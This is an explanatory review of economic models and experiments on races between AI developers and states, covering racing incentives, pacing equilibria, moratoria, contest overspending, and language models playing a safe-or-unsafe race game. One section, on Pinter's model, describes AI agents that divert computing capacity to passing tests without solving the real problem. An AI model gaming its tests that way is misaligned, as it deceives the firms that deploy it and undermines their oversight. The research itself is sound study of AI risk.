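Suppose total hazard falls by V if all three laboratories delay for one more month, and by V/3 if only one does. Waiting lowers that laboratory's expected value by about 0.25% because it would rather have the money sooner, and by another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win. Since it doesn't count the benefit to the other two laboratories, it accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.25%.

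Under a common rule, all three wait together and nobody's odds change. The delay is then worthwhile for them whenever V is at least 0.25%. For N laboratories, the two conditions are

racing: V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

common rule: V ≥ r,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a lead improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. V falls as the laboratories slow down, so racing laboratories stop slowing long before a common rule would have them stop.

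| | Capability research (share of computing power) | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe | Value the laboratories can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 | 75% | 24 |
| Race in which each laboratory counts the harm to all | 3.1% | 37 | 33% | 61 |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 | 12% | 77 |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% | 79 |

The last column shows the laboratories' joint payoff, calculated from the model's formula, on a scale where finishing safely today would be worth 100. Their expected payoff is about 70% lower when they race than under a common rule. Rivals in the lottery contest lose part of the prize through the money they spend trying to win it, whereas the laboratories lose most of it because racing makes it less likely that anyone will survive to collect it.

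Even when research gets only 0.06% of computing power, the work takes less than four times as long in the model. This is because total computing power doubles every six months, and using a quarter as much for research only halves the pace.

Competition can also offset part of the gain from better safety research. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by moving more computing power into capability research, so the chance falls only to 66%. Restraint by one laboratory doesn't help much either. If it alone adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't limit speed, so the incentive to race remains.

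### Two causes that multiply

The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher in the race than under the common rule, because the laboratories compete for the prize and ignore the harm to others. The share of this gap due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which is 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If the laboratories first start to count all the harm, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the last 27 points, or 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

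The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the harm behaves as if every reward for speed were three times as large, including the reward for beating its rivals. This makes it hard to say how much of the result is due to each cause. For policy, it seems more useful to know that weakening either one would help a great deal.

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing laboratories would put half of their computing power into capability research, so the model can't show that real laboratories race this hard. But if they do, and if the danger is this great, the model implies that impatience and disregard for harm are not enough to explain their speed without a valuable prize for arriving early.

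With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule lowers that chance to about 4%, and the contest's average share of the gap drops from 65% to 44%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and ignored harm alone are enough to push the laboratories past the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, but these aren't directly comparable because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff. The model leaves out revenue from customers during the race and holds each laboratory's research share constant.

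### Sharing the findings

In Gan's model, if all three laboratories published every capability finding immediately, they would work from the same frontier. Extra research by one would speed up the others equally, so none could get ahead, and it would make the shared frontier more dangerous. For each month it saved, a laboratory would gain only 0.25% from finishing sooner and would bear the full increase in hazard, V, instead of a third of it. It would therefore choose the same pace as under the common rule.

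Complete sharing thus removes both causes of the race. Armstrong and colleagues found that information can be dangerous, but the two results are compatible because the teams in their model learn how capable their rivals are without gaining any of that capability. Real releases fall well short of complete sharing because laboratories publish late and keep some research private, which restores part of the advantage of being ahead. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings too.

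### Racing towards an expected loss

Tan asks when a developer would deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do all human mental work, even though it expects the result to be bad for itself. Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If the system is safe, the first of two developers to deploy it gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If it is unsafe, each loses 400. Deployment costs 10.

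A developer that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 − 10 = −10. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −0.2 × 400 = −80. It therefore tries to be first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed.

A disaster ten times as costly would change these figures to −730 and −800. Both are much worse, but going first is still better by 70. Tan calls this the cancellation effect, since the cost of disaster appears in both payoffs and drops out of the comparison. If V now stands for the value of a safe system, p for the chance that it is safe, I for the cost of deployment and D for each developer's loss in a disaster, then

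- a developer prefers deploying to letting its rival deploy if pV > I
- it expects to gain by deploying only if pV > I + (1 − p)D.

Tan calls the values of V between these two limits the "suicide region", which runs from 12.5 to 112.5 in the example. A larger D raises only the upper limit, so a worse disaster widens the region instead of discouraging the race. For the two developers together, deployment is worthwhile only if V exceeds 212.5, because both suffer if it goes wrong.

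Distrust can strengthen the incentive to race. If a developer thinks that its own system is 80% safe but its rival's is only 70% safe, its expected loss from being second rises from 80 to 120. The advantage of going first then rises from 70 to 110, and would rise further if the disaster were worse. Each developer can believe that its own system is the safer one. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI accident would by itself slow the race.

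The conclusion depends on each developer believing that its rival will deploy. If each could count on the other to wait, it would compare −10 with 0 and also wait. Tan assumes that the race is already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, whom Tan discusses, begin their analysis before the race starts and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The formula also compares the two roles at a single moment, so it leaves out the safety a developer could gain by working a little longer before its rival is ready. In Gan's model, where delay reduces the danger, the cost of disaster doesn't cancel out, so each laboratory slows down somewhat.

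Sharing the prize would remove the incentive to rush. In the example, guaranteeing the second developer 47% of the value would raise the lower limit from 12.5 to 212.5, so neither would want to go first until deployment was worthwhile for both. The guarantee is only useful if the winner, who may by then be extremely powerful, has to honour it.

### Dividing the same resources among more developers

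In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four. Each additional laboratory brings its own computing power, but Gan sets the hazard so that it doesn't depend on the number of laboratories if they all keep the same research share. The increase therefore comes from the laboratories choosing to race harder, rather than from the added computing power.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda gives much the same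 reason as Tan. Staying out wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe that others caused, so it may as well try to win.

When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the danger falls if there are fewer firms than the same critical number and rises if there are more. With few rivals, a firm can put some of its new resources into safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That would presumably give up some benefits of competition, such as lower prices.

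### When market prices restrain AI

A rival's new capability is mainly a threat in a race, but in an ordinary market it also changes prices, which can make other firms' AI behave better or worse. Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, studies this effect in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In his model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which use some of it for productive work and divert the rest to something their owners don't want, such as passing tests without solving the real problem. The agents value both their firm's profit and their test scores. Diverting more capacity makes an economy-wide loss more likely.

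Prices discourage diversion somewhat. If software agents spend more capacity on gaming tests, they do less useful software work and firms need fewer engineers. Wages then fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable and draws agents back to it. But the danger of a common loss encourages diversion, because it threatens profits but not test scores. In one of Pinter's examples, this feedback is strong enough that the economy can settle with agents diverting either 3% or 87% of capacity, depending on how much diversion they expect.

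In a model with a single industry, Pinter finds that firms usually install too much AI. When all of them expand, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable. The agents then divert part of the new capacity, and a common loss becomes more likely. Each firm ignores its own small contribution to these effects. In a numerical example, firms install 1 unit of capacity, but human welfare would be highest at 0.86.

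With two industries, the answer can reverse. Suppose people use software together with electronic devices. If device makers install more AI and produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Agents in the software industry then have more reason to do useful work with the capacity they already have. Total diversion falls if this shift toward useful work outweighs any extra diversion by the device makers' agents.

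In Pinter's example, the software agents divert 61% of their capacity and the device agents only 0.25%, because the device agents soon run out of rewarding ways to game their tests. Each extra unit of software capacity therefore adds 0.63 units of diversion and lowers welfare, while each extra unit of device capacity reduces total diversion by 0.02 units and raises welfare. Most of the gain from device capacity comes from additional useful work in software, not from lower risk. When Pinter varied the strength of the agents' interest in test scores, more device capacity raised welfare in 25 of 27 cases but reduced total diversion in only 14.

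The benefit also depends on how easily one product can replace the other. If buyers can easily switch from software to devices, scarcity raises the price of software too little to offset higher wages, and the software agents divert more. With labour's share of revenue at 40%, this happens when a 1% rise in the relative price of software makes buyers raise the ratio of devices to software by more than 3.5%. Beyond that point, a small cut in capacity raises welfare in any industry whose agents divert some of their capacity, as long as the feedback from common risk isn't too strong.

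Pinter chose these numbers to show what is possible, not to describe real industries. Even so, a uniform policy on AI capacity looks questionable, because in the two-industry example a small tax on software capacity raises welfare, while the same tax on device capacity lowers it.

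## Models of restraint: when rival AI developers gain by slowing down

The laboratories in Gan's model each choose one research share for the whole race, so they can't respond to one another. Real developers can watch their rivals and change speed, and one firm's slowdown might lead another to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study when two firms that care only about profit would slow down in this way without a government forcing them to. Firms race when they develop at full speed and pace when they hold development to a speed that safety work can match. In 2026, an open letter with more than 1,300 signatories asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing.

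### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, which it can change at any time. The safety threshold is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, both face the same hazard of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the leader then pauses, its existing system stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

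A firm's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at a lower rate β. If both firms race, each firm's capability grows by 1 a year and its profits grow by α − β a year. If both pace along the threshold, each firm's capability grows by g a year and its profits grow by g(α − β) a year.

Suppose that α is 0.30, β is 0.20 and g is 0.5. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. A stream of profits that starts at 1 a year and grows at rate k is worth 1/(r − k) today, where r is the discount rate. A constant hazard λ works like a higher discount rate, because later profits arrive only if no disaster has happened. For two equal firms that start at the threshold, the values are therefore

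joint pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

joint racing: 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth more to both firms when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing, 5% a year in the example. With a 10% hazard and a 15% discount rate, joint pacing is worth 10 times current annual profit, compared with 6.7 times for joint racing.

Pacing requires a higher hazard to be worthwhile when racing is more profitable. If joint racing multiplied each firm's profits by 2.7 every year (α − β = 1), the hazard would have to exceed 50% a year. Faster safety progress lowers the required hazard. In the original example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers it from 5% to 2%.

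### Why firms may race when both would rather pace

Both firms prefer pacing once the hazard passes 5%, but that doesn't mean they will pace. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

| Hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing |
| Between the two limits | 5% to 15% | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 15% | Pacing |

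Below 5%, a firm that starts level with its rival and races forever does at least as well as it would if both raced, whatever the rival does, because the rival can't go faster than racing. The firm would therefore never agree to pace forever.

Now suppose the hazard is 10% and a firm expects its rival to race regardless. If the two are level, slowing down avoids no danger, because the rival will cross the threshold anyway. If the firm is slightly ahead, it can hold the frontier at the threshold until the rival catches up. Each year it does so avoids a 10% hazard but leaves it half a unit less capable than it would have been, which lowers all its later profits by about 15%, so it races instead. When both firms slow down for a year, each loses about 15% through its own slowdown but regains about 10% through its rival's, for a net loss of only about 5%.

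Above 15%, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

In the middle region, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma that the two software firms faced, a firm does best by slowing down if it expects its rival to slow down too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If both firms race here, they have failed to coordinate, because each would slow down if it could count on the other to do the same.

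The threat of a race can sustain such an arrangement. Both firms pace their development, and if either stops, both race forever after. The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium. Both firms benefit from being able to race even though neither does, as with the aggressive option in Myerson's two-round game.

Even when pacing is an equilibrium, the firms may not end up safe. If they are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up costs them too much. At a 10% hazard in the example, evenly matched firms would pause for up to about 3.2 years, but would race if catching up took longer. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, and the example meets their condition for this. The firms in their model count a disaster only as lost profit. Firms that also cared about harm to others would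 pace more readily.

### Hidden models and slow news

AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them. An extension of the model therefore assumes that a rival sees a firm's progress only after a fixed lag, when the firm deploys what it has built. A firm that secretly races for a year builds a lead of half a unit before its rival can respond, and then keeps that lead. With a hazard of 6%, just above the lower limit, firms gain little from pacing and can sustain it only if the lag is no more than about one year. With a hazard of 10%, they can sustain it with a lag of nearly six years, and above 15% the length of the lag doesn't matter.

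Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, inside the companies could shorten the lag. Their extension treats a model as harmless until it is released. If internal models were dangerous too, secret racing would expose a firm to disaster before it earned anything, which would probably make cheating less tempting.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, assumes that a firm that stops can never restart and that the danger lasts only while at least one firm is still advancing. It shows that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that the other will notice and have no reason to continue. If firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium.

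Faster news doesn't always help when the firms distrust each other. Suppose that some firms are reckless and never stop, and each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival isn't one of them. In the paper's numerical example, the hazard is 1 a year, so a disaster would arrive after one year on average:

- If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average, both firms can stop immediately, because waiting for proof is too dangerous. Endless racing is also an equilibrium.
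- If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Neither stops, and disaster is certain.
- If it takes less than about 0.6 years, stopping first begins to pay, because a rival that isn't reckless will soon follow.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse. This holds only if the firms can stop at the same moment without proof, which seems hard to arrange when they trust each other so little.

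### A moratorium that serves each state's own interest

Governments may care less about profit than about who controls the most powerful systems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that could develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. A racing state is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A pausing state takes every precaution and never loses control.

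If one state wins safely, it gets 1 and the other gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W = 1, the loser gets nothing. A loss of control does damage C to each state.

Suppose that the states are equally capable and W = 1. A state whose rival pauses can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) instead of 0.50, so pausing is better if C is above about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing cuts the state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, and the rival may cause a disaster anyway, so pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, as the firms are between 5% and 15%.

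The table, calculated from the model's formulas, shows how this changes. An uncertainty of 0.1 means that a small lead usually decides the race.

| | Both pausing is stable if C is above | Both racing is stable if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| One state leads by 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Uncertainty encourages restraint because cutting corners then improves a developer's chance of winning by less. At 0.2, racing against a pausing rival raises that chance only to 68%. A smaller advantage for the winner also encourages restraint because losing does less harm.

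A large lead can make the leader more careful but an agreement harder to reach. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can take every precaution and still win 62% of the time against a racing rival, so it pauses once C exceeds 1.4. The state behind has little chance of winning unless it races, so it keeps racing until C reaches 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and the other state races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

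Someone always wins in this model, even when both states pause, so the model compares a careful race with a hasty one. In a true moratorium, nobody would win until the ban ended. Roussel and colleagues also cite opinion polls, expert statements and government summits as evidence that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful. These sources show growing concern, but they don't show that any government puts C above 1.6.

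A 2026 essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a simpler calculation. Suppose that nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence, that winning safely is worth G, that a disaster costs D and that the winner's system causes one with probability q. Against a rival that pauses, racing is worth (1 − q)G − qD, so pausing is better when

q > G/(G + D).

If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to make pausing the better choice when the rival also pauses. If the two are equally large, the chance has to be 50%. How bad it would be to lose to the other side doesn't affect this threshold, because a pausing rival isn't going to win, but it does affect how much a state loses by trusting a rival that turns out to be racing. One reader of the essay adds that leaders who hope superintelligence will save them from ageing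 and death may value winning far more than these examples suggest.

### The case for racing

The strongest argument for racing starts from distrust of a rival state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set it out in *Against racing to AGI* before arguing against it. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon and would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. An authoritarian government could use it to entrench its rule over the whole world. If such a government is already racing, or is likely to start, a country that holds back depends on its rival's goodwill to survive.

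Delay also postpones the benefits of AGI that people could control, which might cure diseases and greatly speed up economic growth. Waiting may not make AI much safer, because researchers need powerful models to study, and may need them as assistants, so slowing down AI could slow down safety research too. And if AI begins to speed up AI research, a small lead today could become an enormous one.

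Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first model this view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. They then change the payoffs in three steps.

- **A mutual race falls from 2 to 1.** Faster development leaves safety researchers less time with each generation of models, and a test that reveals danger is of little use to a developer that can't afford to stop. A race also raises the risk of war, since a state that expects to lose may attack first. Better technical methods alone wouldn't solve that problem, and treaties and laws take time.
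- **Racing alone falls from 4 to 3.** Dominance may require a very large lead, which is hard to keep when rivals can steal, copy or sabotage the leading system.
- **Mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5.** The two sides can share safety research and agree on tests, which also lowers the risk of conflict.

The first change leaves racing as the dominant choice. The second removes racing's advantage when the rival holds back, and the third turns the game into a stag hunt. The payoffs only rank the outcomes, so the conclusion depends on whether racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. Someone who expects AGI to bring lasting dominance with little risk of losing control could reasonably reject that ranking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also don't estimate the losses from delay, which may seem decisive to anyone who thinks the danger is small.

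They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They doubt that any such rival exists, and argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race. In 2025 they thought that no full race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and talent still moved between countries. Tan's *The Suicide Region* instead describes the United States and China as accelerating their investment even though they acknowledge that it could end in catastrophe.

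A government that distrusts its rival would need a way to check that the rival is keeping an agreement. Large data centres are relatively easy to monitor, but more efficient algorithms may eventually let developers build dangerous systems without large data centres. Inspections can also expose secrets. Penalties would have to outweigh the gain from cheating, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for such penalties. States could instead threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This might gain time, but if cyberattacks failed, states might resort to missiles and risk nuclear war.

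### What the disagreement depends on

The formal models make quite different assumptions:

| Model | Players | What a player can respond to | What creates the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing | Two firms | The rival's capability, at once or after a lag | Capability above the safety threshold |
| Fudenberg and Koh, stopping | Two firms | News that the rival has stopped | Further advances by the leading firm |
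| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Nothing, since both choose once | Victory by a state that raced |
| Gan | Three laboratories in the main example | Nothing, since research shares stay fixed | Every laboratory's models and research |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number of firms | Nothing, since firms choose once | Resources spent on speed instead of safety |

The models disagree partly because they differ in whether developers can respond to one another. If Gan's laboratories could watch one another and adjust, the threat of a faster race might persuade them to hold back. But Roussel and colleagues find a stable pause without any such threat, because in their model a disaster can be much worse than losing the race. The fully hostile teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model regard the two as equally bad.

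All three models of restraint have only two players, and in the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding firms makes racing worse. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument about visible stops extends to larger groups, since each firm knows that if it stops, the remaining firms will see it. Trust is harder to extend, because even if each of a firm's five rivals independently has a 90% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all five are willing is only 59%.

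The restraint models also assume that slowing down removes the danger or lets safety catch up. If a powerful system instead brought a permanent background risk, stopping would only prevent that risk from growing. Fudenberg and Koh find that a severe but constant risk does nothing to stop a race. A higher constant risk can even prolong it, because the firms have less future to lose.

The most important difference may be the prize. Profits in the pacing model rise smoothly with capability, and a firm that falls behind can always start racing again. In Gan's model, laboratories compete for a prize that depends on who arrives first, and the case for racing assumes that the winner could dominate everyone else. If winning once could bring permanent control, the loser could not retaliate, so the threat of retaliation would no longer sustain pacing.

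## Race and contest experiments with people and language models

The formal models mostly assume that players work out their best choice and make it. Economists have tested this since the 1980s by having people compete for real money. In a typical experiment, participants receive a budget and decide how much of it to spend on tickets, and a computer draws the winner, as in Tullock's lottery.

Millner and Pratt ran the first experiment of this kind in 1989, with pairs of people competing for $8. The theory predicts that each person will spend $2, but they spent $2.24 on average. Most later participants overspent by much more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies and found significant overspending in 28. Median spending was 72% above the prediction, and the 28 studies ranged from 10% to 256% above it.

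At the median rate, two rivals for a $100 prize would spend $43 each instead of $25, and each would still gain $7 on average. Four rivals would spend $32 each instead of $19, for a total of $129, so each would lose about $7 on average.

Losses of this kind are common in the experiments. Sheremeta gives average spending for 39 versions of the contest, and in 20 of them the players together spent more than the prize was worth. This happened in 3 of the 18 two-player versions, by less than 3% each time, and in 17 of the 21 versions with three or more players. In one extreme case, nine people competing for 1,000 tokens spent a total of 2,934, although the theory predicts 889.

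### Why people overspend

One explanation is that people make mistakes. Someone who picks an amount at random spends half their budget on average, whatever the predicted amount. Sheremeta tested this in 2011 with groups of four competing for 120 tokens, where the predicted spending is 22.5 tokens each. Participants spent an average of 29.3 tokens with a budget of 60 and 21.0 with a budget of 40, compared with the 30 and 20 expected from random choice. But a smaller budget also makes people poorer, which may make them more careful.

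Mistakes would also explain why overspending grows with the number of players. In the experiment that included the groups of nine, people spent 325 tokens each against one rival, 302 against three and 326 against eight. Predicted spending falls from 250 tokens against one rival to 99 against eight, but actual spending hardly changed. Players also lose fairly little by making mistakes. In a group of four, a player who spends twice the predicted amount while the others follow the theory still keeps 40% of the predicted profit.

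People may also enjoy winning. After 30 rounds of another contest, Sheremeta asked participants to bid for a prize worth nothing, and more than 40% of them paid something. Those who paid more for this prize also tended to spend more on the real one. Some may have been confused or felt that the experimenter expected a bid.

Concern for rank has a similar effect. Spending a token on tickets lowers rivals' expected earnings as well as the spender's own chance of a safe profit, so it appeals to people who mainly want to finish ahead. Mago and colleagues fitted a model that included both motives to their participants' choices and estimated that 51% valued winning for its own sake, while 67% cared about earning more than the others.

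Misjudged probabilities explain less of the overspending. People tend to overrate small chances and underrate large ones, which could make them overspend in big groups but should make them underspend in pairs. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, adds impulsiveness as an explanation, which researchers measured with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. These explanations are compatible, and the experiments haven't settled how much each contributes.

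How the prize is awarded also affects spending. Tullock's formula predicts the same spending whether one player wins the whole prize or the players divide it. In experiments, players spend closer to the prediction when they divide the prize, perhaps because nobody wins outright and everyone can see more clearly what their money bought. Firms that compete for market share, like the two software firms, may therefore overspend less than firms that compete for a single licence.

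Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in a later survey also called *Experimental Research on Contests*, report overspending in all-pay auctions with more than two bidders, but not consistently with two. In *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests*, some bidders in all-pay auctions spent more than they could expect the prize to be worth even if they won it. Chowdhury and colleagues add that overspending usually shrinks as people repeat a simple contest, although it persisted in some longer contests, such as a laboratory tug-of-war.

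The theory often underestimates the waste in a contest, but it seems a reasonable guide to what makes a contest more wasteful. As the models imply, larger prizes and additional rivals raise total spending, and a mismatch between strong and weak players lowers it.

Participants can also avoid the contest. When two rivals could talk to each other, they usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In other experiments, people often flipped a coin instead of competing, even when one was stronger or the loser did not have to accept the result.

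### A race between two imaginary companies

Contest experiments measure wasted money, but AI developers may also take risks to get ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied such risk-taking with pairs of people who played rival technology companies online. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

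Players also earned a little in every round. If both played Safe, each got 1 token, and if both played Unsafe, each got 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. However, playing Unsafe risked a setback, which made a player lose everything earned in the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

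The table shows how many tokens a player can expect from making the same choice in every round of a race of average length (nine rounds).

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so there is no social dilemma. At the higher levels, both players would prefer that they both stay safe, but each is strongly tempted to be a little reckless, because playing Unsafe just once in nine rounds beats a rival who always plays Safe. That one move is worth an average of 103 tokens at a maximum risk of 60% and 99 at 90%.

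Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels. This may be partly because an occasional Unsafe move earns almost as much at one level as at the other. Participants had also chosen among six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 tokens to a coin flip between 2 and 70, and these choices didn't predict how they played the race.

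The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results. Its participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests that people do respond to a large enough change in risk. But this group played later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of participants in the 60% version. Once the regressions controlled for such differences, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

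### Following a rival and falling behind

The other findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern is that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in a simple regression.

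A preregistered type of regression that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout gives a weaker result. After a participant's own Safe move, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds by only about a third. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if no real link existed, was 0.057, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

The evidence on race position depends even more on the regression:

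| Regression | Odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Same effect of position in every situation | 11% higher | Below 0.1 |
| Effect may depend on the last moves; both were Safe | 21% lower | 0.113 |
| The same, also allowing for the first-round choice | 26% lower | 0.048 |
| Preregistered type; both last moves were Safe | 25% lower | 0.064 |

The simplest regression therefore links being ahead to more Unsafe play, the opposite of the claim in the paper's title. The other three link falling behind to Unsafe play, but only after both players have just chosen Safe, and only one of these three results is statistically significant at the usual threshold. When the participant has just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, each step ahead is associated with 19% higher odds of Unsafe play in the third regression.

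One reason for the confusion is that Unsafe moves are faster, so people who like to play Unsafe are often ahead. Even when both players have just chosen Safe, a participant can be behind only because the rival made more Unsafe moves earlier, so what looks like fear of losing could partly be delayed retaliation. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their regressions don't isolate the effect of one move on the next. Their data give more support to the idea that people copy a reckless rival than to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless.

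### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the same race with language models. They compared seven endpoints (specific models as offered online by a provider), pairing each with copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano did so 54% of the time, close to the 56% for humans.

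The models also responded differently to risk. Gemini-3-Flash always chose Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 54% of the time at 90%. GPT-5-nano chose it 12% to 15% of the time at all three risk levels. Claude Opus 5 chose it almost always at the lowest level and almost never at the highest.

A model could match the human average and still play differently from people. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among the human players. Three of these patterns accounted for 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences. Many of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of the eleven, even though its average was nearly human.

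Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger groups, and neither became steadily more or less reckless as rivals were added:

| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of more competition. In the larger groups, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as in the human data, that these players were leading because they had often chosen Unsafe.

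Describing the executive as the most risk-loving rather than the most cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk, measured before they played, made almost no difference.

A model can give a valid answer in every round without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues therefore tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules and the arithmetic. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly 37% of the time and updated it correctly after a move 22% of the time. This model wasn't one of the seven, and those may do the arithmetic better. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer a strategy from a plausible series of moves.

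A model's Unsafe play also rose, from 52% to 61%, when the researchers showed it the immediate consequences of each choice without changing the rules. Only 3% of first-round choices differed, so most of the gap developed in later rounds, as each move altered the rest of the race.

### From games to firms and states

Experiments can establish causes when researchers change one feature of a game and hold the rest fixed, so the findings on prizes, extra rivals and communication in contests are fairly convincing. But in the AI race experiment, everyone played against a rival, and Unsafe moves paid more in every round anyway, so the experiment can't show how much of the recklessness came from rivalry. A version in which some people developed the technology alone for a guaranteed prize would help to answer that.

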